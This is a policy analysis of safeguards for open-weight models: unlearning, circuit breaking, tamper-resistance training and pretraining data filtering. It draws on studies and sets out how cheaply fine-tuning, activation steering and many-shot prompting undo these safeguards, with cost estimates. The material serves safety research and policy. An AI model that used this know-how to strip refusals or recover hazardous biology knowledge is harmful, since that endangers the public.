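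Both studies measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, which is not quite the same as measuring whether it has dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology might agree to help and then give useless advice. The results are therefore strong evidence against safeguards that protect refusals and somewhat weaker evidence against unlearning. But Kuo and colleagues chose this attack because pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge, and evidence from Deeb and Roger suggests that most of it remains after unlearning.

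There is also very little evidence about how these methods perform on large models. Che and colleagues, Qi and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* all used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. A company releasing a model with a trillion parameters would have to find out for itself whether any of the methods still works at that size, and what side effects it has.

### Whether it is enough to raise the cost

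Defenders of these methods reasonably reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, as long as it takes long enough to break. Qi and colleagues, who criticize the methods, accept that current versions may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools. Deeb and Roger similarly write that safety may not require removing information completely if it is hard enough to reach.

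The first problem with this reply is that the added cost is small. At the rate estimated earlier for *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps of fine-tuning on a model of about seven billion parameters cost about $2.50 and take half an hour. If the price rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $1,000, and the attacker would need access to enough hardware. Most of that difficulty comes from the model's size and would exist without any safeguard. Casper and colleagues argue that even the thousands of steps needed to defeat much stronger safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier. The attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, but the attacks in Che and colleagues' study needed no more than 128 examples.

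The comparison with a safe is also misleading because nobody interrupts a person who is working on a downloaded file. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may go off or a guard may come by in that time. Someone attacking a downloaded model can start again after every failure and share the first success, and Qi and colleagues showed how much an attacker can achieve in five attempts.

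An attacker will also use the easiest method available. TAR makes fine-tuning harder, but this helps little if the attacker can get the same answers without fine-tuning, and the 2026 tests suggest that this is often possible.

The reply is much stronger for people who would never deliberately tamper with a model. Someone who only types questions into a model faces a real obstacle if the developer has used circuit breaking. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best of five prompt attacks raised the model's WMDP-Bio score only from 26% to 28%. That result is probably optimistic, since Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written prompts got past RMU even though it had resisted many automated ones. Still, circuit breaking reduced the model's general ability very little. The reply is also stronger for users who weaken a safeguard by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.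 Qi and colleagues consider protecting against such accidents a worthwhile goal in itself, although the methods they tested often failed at this too.

The view that the methods are not ready explains the absence of TAR very well, since TAR damages the model, costs a lot and withstands only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. It is less convincing for circuit breaking. A few steps of fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, but they can also undo ordinary refusal training, which developers of open-weight models use routinely. A company that uses refusal training but rejects circuit breaking must have some reason besides tamper resistance. It might not want its model to lose knowledge of biology, or it might doubt that anyone would notice the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues, who also tried combining circuit breaking with data filtering, rated both methods as "useful – but not unbreakable" for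 open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that methods applied after pretraining are fundamentally unable to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge from a model. They suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining. They also suggest studying models that never learned a subject, to see what real ignorance looks like inside a network and train other models towards that state.

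## The view that the methods are not ready: removing hazardous data before training

RMU, circuit breaking and TAR all start from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and most of what they suppress stays in the weights. Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training text, so fine-tuning has no suppressed knowledge to recover. Filtering therefore has the best claim of any method to being ready for a major open release. The fullest public test of that claim is *Deep Ignorance*, which the open-model research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2025.

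### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues had to check more than 400 million documents, so they screened all of them with a test that uses little compute, then ran a more careful test only on the documents it flagged.

The low-compute test flags a document as suspect if it contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178. To compile the list, O'Brien and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about 15,000 of the dual-use biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped terms that turned up mostly in general biology papers. The final list contains "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory B cells".

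In tests on labelled documents, such a list flagged 98% of those on hazardous subjects. But when the test set included web pages as well as scientific papers, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The careful test was a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. The classifier split each suspect document into pieces and estimated the probability that each piece was hazardous. Under the very strict threshold, a document was removed if any piece scored above about 1%.

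By their figures, the list flags 84,200 of every million pretraining documents and lets the rest through. Both main versions of the filter discard all the flagged documents without running the classifier on them. Mid-training text contains more science, so the list flags 93,600 documents per million. The "strong" filter discards all of these too, while the "weak" filter sends them to the classifier, which discards 49,600 and keeps the other 44,000.

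The result depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. In a further version, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both phases and raised the threshold to 50%, which removed only 9,400 of every million pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the list had flagged. If those 9,400 were the truly hazardous ones and the list had caught 98% of all such documents, filtering would have made hazardous text scarce but still missed about 190 documents in every million, or nearly 80,000 across the whole pretraining set.

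O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings, so any difference between them should come from the data. The filtered models repeated some of their text to replace what was removed. The table gives their WMDP-Bio scores on the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options, and on the version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

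| Model | Removed per million pretraining documents | Removed per million mid-training documents | Score on the 868 questions | Score without options side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 84,200 | 93,600 | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 84,200 | 49,600 | 34.0% | 26.8% |

On the version of the test that does not show the answer options side by side, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so they seem to have learned little from any hazardous text the filter missed. Their general-knowledge scores barely changed. But even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a commercial model.

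### What fine-tuning did to the filtered models

The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* used training data that was ideal for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all 24,453 dual-use biology papers in Li and colleagues' collection, which had also supplied the WMDP questions and the filter's list of terms. They ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

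The filtered models' scores rose, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The experiment stopped there, so full recovery might take longer. Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance, which makes filtering look weaker than the experiment supports. However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack would probably work better than theirs.

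Counting in steps also overstates how much heavier this attack was than earlier ones. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 500 steps with at most 128 examples a step, and Qi and colleagues for up to 1,000 steps with at most 64, so neither used more than 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples a step, so their 10,000 steps come to 160,000 examples, two and a half times that maximum. The difference between the safeguards was much larger, since the unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

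The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter more to most developers. Companies that download a model often train it further on their own documents without meaning to tamper with its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working even though the model had seen no new hazardous biology. A developer who filters can tell customers that ordinary customisation is unlikely to bring the knowledge back.

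A third kind of tampering, which alters the model's activations while it answers, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. It failed when the model could not compare the options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that began with 16 worked examples.

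Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information may not be the only reason the filtered models recovered more slowly. They conclude that filtering can help but cannot by itself certify tamper resistance.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model can use a paper that was filtered out of its training data if the user pastes the paper into the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 dual-use biology papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when given them.

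Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous biology, whether the text comes from memory or from the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

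They respond to their own result by arguing that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for simple facts. It is weaker for a user who cannot understand the paper, since explaining and applying technical text is much of what a capable model is for. The experiment cannot settle the point, because every answer was in the abstract, so it tested reading comprehension and not whether a model never trained on virology could combine many papers into a workable plan. A model with 6.9 billion parameters probably could not do that, with or without filtered training data. The question is open for models that routinely search the web and work through long documents, and it matters more with each generation.

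Filtering also does little to make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another group, one of which was trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed. Compared with the unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to get to comply by filling the prompt with examples. They suspect that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, whereas attitudes such as toxicity require no precise knowledge. A company that filters out hazardous biology would still need refusal training for everything else.

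### What it costs to reverse the filter

Maiwald and colleagues based their $50 estimate for undoing this filter on O'Brien and colleagues' report of about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. They assumed that the 17 hours covered all four runs:

- 17 hours × 2 chips = 34 chip-hours for the four runs, or 8.5 for an average run;
- a run that adjusts all the weights takes longer than one that does not, so about 10 chip-hours;
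- 10 chip-hours × $5 an hour = $50.

If the 17 hours were for a single run, the bill would be 34 × $5 = $170, and neither amount would stop anyone serious.

O'Brien and colleagues do not dispute this. They write that their attack was small in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost. In a plain-language account, they say they chose the word "resistance" over "robustness" for this reason, and hope resistance is enough against people who are short of data. The disagreement is therefore about whether data is hard to get.

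The main evidence that a good fine-tuning set is hard to assemble is that Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that such a set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material might cost more, because the person assembling it would have to recognise it. But the $200,000 also paid for thousands of expert-written test questions in three subjects, and an attacker does not need those questions. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and Li and colleagues share the collection with researchers who register.

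A developer can only filter out text that it has already collected, and most of that text comes from the public web, so most of what the filter removes is still available to everyone. The attacker lacks the selection, meaning someone's judgement about which few thousand of several hundred million documents are worth using. That judgement has some value, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed when they published their models and code. Nobody has measured how good the selection needs to be, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and the success of the attack is poorly understood. For the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, the relevant sequences are mostly public, and they left the cost of finding them out of their estimate.

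The skill required is a weaker barrier. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people could not currently fine-tune a language model. But stripping out refusals takes much the same skill, and people have already done that to thousands of models. AI coding agents can also do a growing share of the engineering. Filtering does add one difficulty, because someone without training in biology cannot easily tell whether a retrained model's answers are correct, whereas anyone can see whether a model has stopped refusing.

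The judgement needed to choose the data is thus the more plausible barrier, though its strength is unknown. It would not stop a trained biologist with some computing experience, but it would stop someone who relies on downloading a model with its refusals removed and asking it questions, at least until somebody uploads a retrained copy.

### Filtering in larger models

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by commercial standards. A company with a trillion-parameter model would want to know whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

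Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical content from the training data, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared two filters. One removes whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The other replaces individual flagged tokens with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the document in place. Token-level filtering is useful because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in those documents.

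They expressed the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally well on the removed subject

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. This means the token-filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also found that, given enough pretraining compute, even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer lowers its threshold so that it removes more.

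Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others. Their main aim was to avoid training a separate model for each filter, so they added small modules to a model's layers and steered text on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity mainly into the matching module during pretraining. A developer can then delete a module before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. The reduced model behaved much like one trained on filtered data, and it did better than filtering when only some of the hazardous text was labeled.

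These results concern what a model knows before anyone attacks it. The evidence on whether larger models are harder to retrain is mixed. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. For every method, larger models needed fewer tokens relative to their pretraining compute, and unlearning with RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models, where the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect that a larger attack would partly succeed even against filtered models.

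Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results also weaken the headline claim of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering is more than ten times as durable as competing methods. In their largest models, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, while token filtering withstood 13 times as many. Part of the discrepancy may come from how each study measured recovery. Rathi and Radford stopped when the model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, and a model can improve at that by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which requires facts. The subjects and model sizes also differed, so it is still unclear how much of the tenfold advantage would remain under the same test.

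If the cost of the $50 attack rose in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $20,000 for a model as large as Kimi K3. This estimate is rough and probably too high for the many large models that use only some of their parameters on each token. That amount would deter a curious individual but hardly a well-funded group.

Developers might worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had only medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So the worry is justified for document filtering, the simpler method, which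 O'Brien and colleagues used.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection from filtering by also teaching their models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dual-use papers with wrong facts, in one version with subtle errors and in another with so many that the text was close to nonsense, and mixed the results into mid-training. This failed, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models became familiar with biological language and got better at guessing.

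A simpler idea has done better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the removed documents as negative examples. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In its simplest form the extra step is

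θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the model's prediction error on the removed documents, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, η for the ordinary step size and c for a multiplier that sets the strength, usually 5. Researchers call this gradient ascent. Applied to a finished model it tends to damage general abilities, but here the ordinary training steps in between kept repairing the damage.

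Training software keeps a running memory of recent updates, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate memories for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When the two kinds of steps shared a memory, the model seemed to know far less medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of this difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

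The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. RMU was applied here in addition to filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Token filtering | Filtering plus suppression (DETER) | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 times |
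| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grew steeply with model size, which was not true of any other method in the comparison. Document filtering alone stayed at about 100,000 tokens at every size. If the trend continued, suppression could become a much greater obstacle in a model hundreds of times larger, but four small models are weak evidence for that, and Glarou and Jaggi do not claim it.

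In absolute terms the resistance is still tiny. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. At the rate behind the $50 estimate, scaled down for the smaller model and shorter attack, they would cost about five cents. The attacks overcame every method in the study within their budget. On medical exam questions, as opposed to predicting medical papers, DETER's lead over token filtering had also vanished by the end of the longest attacks. The study trained each model only once and tested only medical knowledge, so it does not show that the method would work on hazardous virology.

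*DETER* also can't explain why the developers in Casper and colleagues' review held back, because Glarou and Jaggi published it in 2026 and the documents for those ten model families date from 2024 and 2025. *DETER* is better evidence about the next few years, because it suggests that filtering can be made much more durable than it was in 2025.

### The price of retraining as a ceiling

The durability of any safeguard has a limit, however, because an attacker has no reason to spend more on undoing a filter than it would cost to train an equally good model without one. Each training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues use for that chip, the limit for a model of this kind is about $62,500. The $50 attack costs less than a thousandth of that, so in principle filtering could be made much more durable.

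In practice, the ceiling on an attacker's costs is lower, because a filtered model already has grammar, reasoning and general knowledge, and the attacker has to pay only to teach it the missing subject. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Training the model on all the removed text, at the full price of pretraining, would cost roughly $5,000.

The ceiling also falls over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, while a public model keeps whatever protection it had at release. If the cost of training fell fourfold each year, for example, $62,500 would shrink to about $1,000 in three years. Even a perfect filter would therefore protect small and medium-sized models for only a few years. Filtering is more useful for much larger models, because retraining one costs many millions of dollars and few attackers could afford that. The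 ceiling would still drop to almost nothing if another developer published an equally capable model with the knowledge intact.

This weakens one version of the "not ready" argument. Someone with enough money will always be able to undo filtering on a small model, so lasting protection is not a sensible condition for using it at that size. Developers of very large models have a better reason to hesitate, because the published experiments comparing filtered and unfiltered language models stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and a very large model can be hundreds of times that size.

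## The view that the safeguards cost too much to build in

Developers have to pay for filtering before pretraining starts, when they don't yet know whether the filter works. Among the safeguards applied to a finished model, RMU is cheap and TAR is expensive, but neither lasts long under attack, so the cost argument matters most for filtering. Filtering requires computing, labelled examples and engineers' time, and it risks spoiling a training run. Good published figures exist only for the computing.

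### Computing

O'Brien and colleagues put the computing for their entire filtering pipeline at 0.83% of what they used to train the model. That includes using a large language model to produce labels and examples for the classifier. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25%. The rest was preparation, which a developer does once, however large the corpus is.

The same filter takes up a much larger share of training when measured in chip time. The run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is 18% of the chip time used to train one model, and costs about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The two percentages differ because the chips did at most a twentieth as much arithmetic per hour while filtering as while training. A production team could probably narrow that gap, but 18% is the safer starting point for an estimate.

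Either share shrinks as models grow. A classifier reads each token once, while training must also work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. By the usual approximation, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, and running a classifier with p parameters over the same text takes 2 × p × D. So

classifier's share of training = p / 3P

Rathi and Radford used a classifier with 224 million parameters. Running a classifier that size over every token would add about 0.07% to the computing needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count towards the model's size here. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that labelling a corpus for another purpose also takes a fixed amount of computing, and that models of any size can reuse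 the labels.

Two larger jobs help check the scaling. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports running a classifier for educational quality over 15 trillion tokens, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes sorting 24 trillion tokens of web text into categories with a half-billion-parameter model. The table scales all three jobs to 24 trillion tokens in proportion to the amount of text and prices every chip at $4 an hour, though the Essential-Web job ran on AMD chips.

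| Job | Tokens processed | Chip-hours | Chip-hours for 24 trillion tokens | Cost for 24 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology filter (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion | 2,880 | 126,000 | $500,000 |
| Quality classifier (*The FineWeb Datasets*) | 15 trillion | 6,000 | 9,600 | $38,000 |
| Sorting by category (*Essential-Web v1.0*) | 24 trillion | 90,000 | 90,000 | $360,000 |

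Even the highest figure is half a percent of a $100 million training run.

The estimate for the biology filter depends on assumptions that could fail, including that a word list clears more than 90% of documents before the classifier sees them. A list for hacking would probably flag much more, since its vocabulary overlaps with ordinary programming. Even if the classifier had to read all the pretraining text, though, that would take only about 2.6% of the computing used to train O'Brien and colleagues' small model. The estimate also assumes one subject, one pass and mostly English text, and that a small classifier is accurate enough for a model that learns more from each document the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

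### Labels, languages and new kinds of training data

The cost argument is stronger when it concerns expert labor. A classifier needs examples of what to remove, and for weapons-related text, someone who can tell a dangerous paper from a merely technical one has to choose them. O'Brien and colleagues could start from the papers Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. A developer filtering a different subject would have to build its own collection first.

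Using a very capable model to judge which text to remove from training data is expensive. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Running it over the full corpus cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a model trained only on primary-school material, estimates that labelling the whole FineWeb-Edu dataset with a commercial model would cost about $46 million. That is roughly $35 per million tokens, which presumably allows for long prompts or several passes. A cost on that scale would explain why developers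 don't filter this way.

Rathi and Radford labelled their training data without experts. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of describable features, had Claude pick out the features related to medicine, and marked the tokens that activated them. They then trained a small classifier on those marks. They also found that token classifiers can improve on weak labels, while document classifiers cannot. This should make labelling much cheaper, but the method may work less well for hazardous knowledge. Medicine is a broad subject that any capable model recognises, whereas a single paper can contain both vaccine research and weapons research.

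Another way to save on labels is to tolerate mistakes in them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's neurons and attention heads for a subject, let the labelled text on that subject update only those parts, and set them to zero after training. What the model learned from text the labels had missed also tended to end up in those parts. On a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. But it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, which on a $100 million run would cost about $6 million, far more than the filter it replaces.

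Filtering out hazardous material takes more work when the training data includes several languages or images. The pretraining text in *Deep Ignorance* was English web pages, with no images. A developer of a multilingual model needs word lists and labelled examples in each major language, or evidence that a classifier trained in English works in the others. For images, the computing is again trivial. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that converting the 400 million image–text pairs of a standard dataset into a form that software can sort took about 24 chip-hours. Recognising that a diagram shows a hazardous laboratory procedure is harder and requires labelled diagrams.

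Not all training data comes from the web. Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, which can bring back facts that the filter took out. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot ran this kind of training across hundreds of task domains. A document filter is little use here, because a programming task can teach a model to find and exploit bugs without containing any words a filter would flag. Someone has to review the tasks, or at least their categories.

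None of the published studies reports the engineering hours this work takes. The closest measure is the list of contributions in *Deep Ignorance*, which shows that one researcher on a team of ten led both the filtering and the pretraining. A company covering four subjects, twenty languages, images and reinforcement-learning tasks would need several times as many people, which is still a small team for a leading developer.

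Filtering also reduces the text available for training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which, with enough computing, training without a quality filter worked best, partly because every filter leaves less to learn from. A developer short of good text would be reluctant to discard 8% of its documents. Strict filters can remove far more: the one in *LittleLearner* kept only 35–42% of the documents it was supposed to allow. But O'Brien and colleagues' loosest filter removed less than 1% of pretraining documents, so the loss depends mostly on how good the classifier is and how cautious the developer wants to be.

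### Finding out late

A developer can test a classifier in an afternoon, but the result may not predict how filtering with it will affect the model. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude. They then tried a two-stage filter, in which a small classifier passed documents to the Claude-based classifier that had ranked first in the test. Models pretrained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents Claude wrote were too unlike real pretraining text. The small classifier, which had ranked second, lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% when used alone, about a third of the way to chance.

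Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that a filter was ineffective only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. For a flagship model, this could be very expensive, even if the filter itself takes little compute. This risk is probably the best cost-based reason not to filter training data.

Developers can limit the damage by testing filters on smaller models first. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and threw out the bad filter before going further. A compute contract of $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, including those with less effective filters. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars can afford a test at that price. If filters become more effective as models get larger, as Rathi and Radford found, a test on small models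 would understate the benefit.

A developer whose filter makes a mistake also rarely has to retrain from scratch. If the filter let too much through, the developer has roughly the model it would have had without a filter, and can release it with the safeguards it was going to use anyway. If the filter removed too much and the model is poor at ordinary biology, the developer can train it on the removed documents, which for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter would add about 8% to the cost of pretraining. Filtering is weak against attackers because a model can learn the missing subject later, but this also makes a mistake cheaper to repair. It is uncertain, though, whether a large model learns a subject as well late in training as it would have from the start. A full retraining is necessary only if the developer has promised that the model will lack the knowledge, or cannot release a model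 that has it.

### Delay and ordinary lag

Time may matter more to a developer than money, since a model released a few months late can lose its place to a competitor's. At the rate of the *Deep Ignorance* run, 1,000 chips would filter 24 trillion tokens in only a little over five days, and engineers can do this while other preparations for training continue. Creating the labels and doing a trial run would take longer, probably weeks or months the first time and less for each later model.

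*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, came out in August 2025, the same month that Chen and colleagues described Anthropic's experiments. All ten model families in Casper and colleagues' review were out by mid-October, so their developers had no time to read either study, filter a corpus, and train and release a large model on it. This lag is enough to explain why none of them used the published recipe.

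Cost alone does not explain why data filtering was neglected for so long. OpenAI had already filtered the data for gpt-oss when O'Brien and colleagues published their study, which points out that private companies had the computing power and expertise to study the method all along. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the neglect to the cost of pretraining, which kept universities and non-profits out, and to companies' reluctance to reveal details of their training.

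Later releases are a better test of lag. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, eleven months after *Deep Ignorance*. K3 was a new base model, and the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* credits part of its efficiency to changes in the "data recipes". Moonshot was therefore changing its training data at about the right time, but it did not mention a safety filter at launch. Eleven months looks long enough to add a classifier, but if Moonshot settled the corpus in late 2025, it had only a few months to do so.

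The lag is also longer because developers build several releases on one base model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5 and K3.1 Pro. A developer that doesn't filter the data for one full pretraining run has to wait for the next. On 24 October 2026, fourteen months after *Deep Ignorance* and three months after K3, Reuters reported that Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Moonshot made this change in a release that did not need a new base model, where a mistake costs much less to correct. This is what one would expect if fear of spoiling a pretraining run were holding developers back.

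The lag between research and adoption will become a weaker explanation with each new base model. By the end of 2026, a developer starting one will have had more than a year to read the research.

### Developers that already filter for quality

Large developers already run most of the pipeline that a hazard filter needs. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a popular way of selecting pretraining text: train a classifier to tell a small set of excellent documents from ordinary ones, score every document in the corpus, and keep the highest scorers. A hazard filter does the same with examples of hazardous text, but discards the highest scorers. For a developer with such a pipeline, the extra computing is one more score per document. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs already do basic filtering for safety.

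These developers use far more than 1% of their computing to improve quality. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a paper on training very small reasoning models, reports about 6,800 chip-hours for data selection and 38,600 for training, so selection took about 15% of the total. The paper describes this as efficient. The comparison makes a hazard filter look slightly easier to justify than it is, because selection always takes a high share when the model is small, and because better data improves the product while removing virology data does not. But it is implausible that a company willing to use that much computing for quality could not spare enough for a hazard filter.

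Cost is a better explanation for a university group, such as the one behind Llada-8B, which may have neither the pipeline nor anyone qualified to label hazardous biology. For Alibaba, Google or Moonshot, the hard parts are deciding what counts as hazardous in every language and format, and accepting some risk to a flagship model. The first would take a modest team, and the second would take a trial run costing less than 1% of the full training run.

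## The view that the safeguards remove useful abilities

Even a filter that is inexpensive to run can be not worth using if it removes knowledge people need. Roland and colleagues point out that vaccine makers need much of the same knowledge as bioweapons developers. People who protect computer networks also need to know how others break into them. Open release makes the loss harder to repair. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests from the public while allowing them from a laboratory whose identity it has checked, but knowledge missing from published weights is missing for everyone who downloads them.

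People also choose open-weight models so they can adapt them. Casper and colleagues say that the freedom to use and adapt a model without central control is key to the benefits of open release. A safeguard that made models harder to retrain would weaken one of the main reasons for choosing an open model.

### Biology

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues randomly sampled what the weak filter had discarded from the mid-training data and found an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a report on oil prices, both of which mention Covid-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They also found ordinary medical text, including papers on the causes of Crohn's disease and on blood markers in hepatitis B patients, and an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics.

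The models nevertheless did about as well as before on general tests. The table gives their scores on MMLU (general knowledge), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The last row shows the results when the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both phases of training, at its very strict threshold.

| Model | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
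|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
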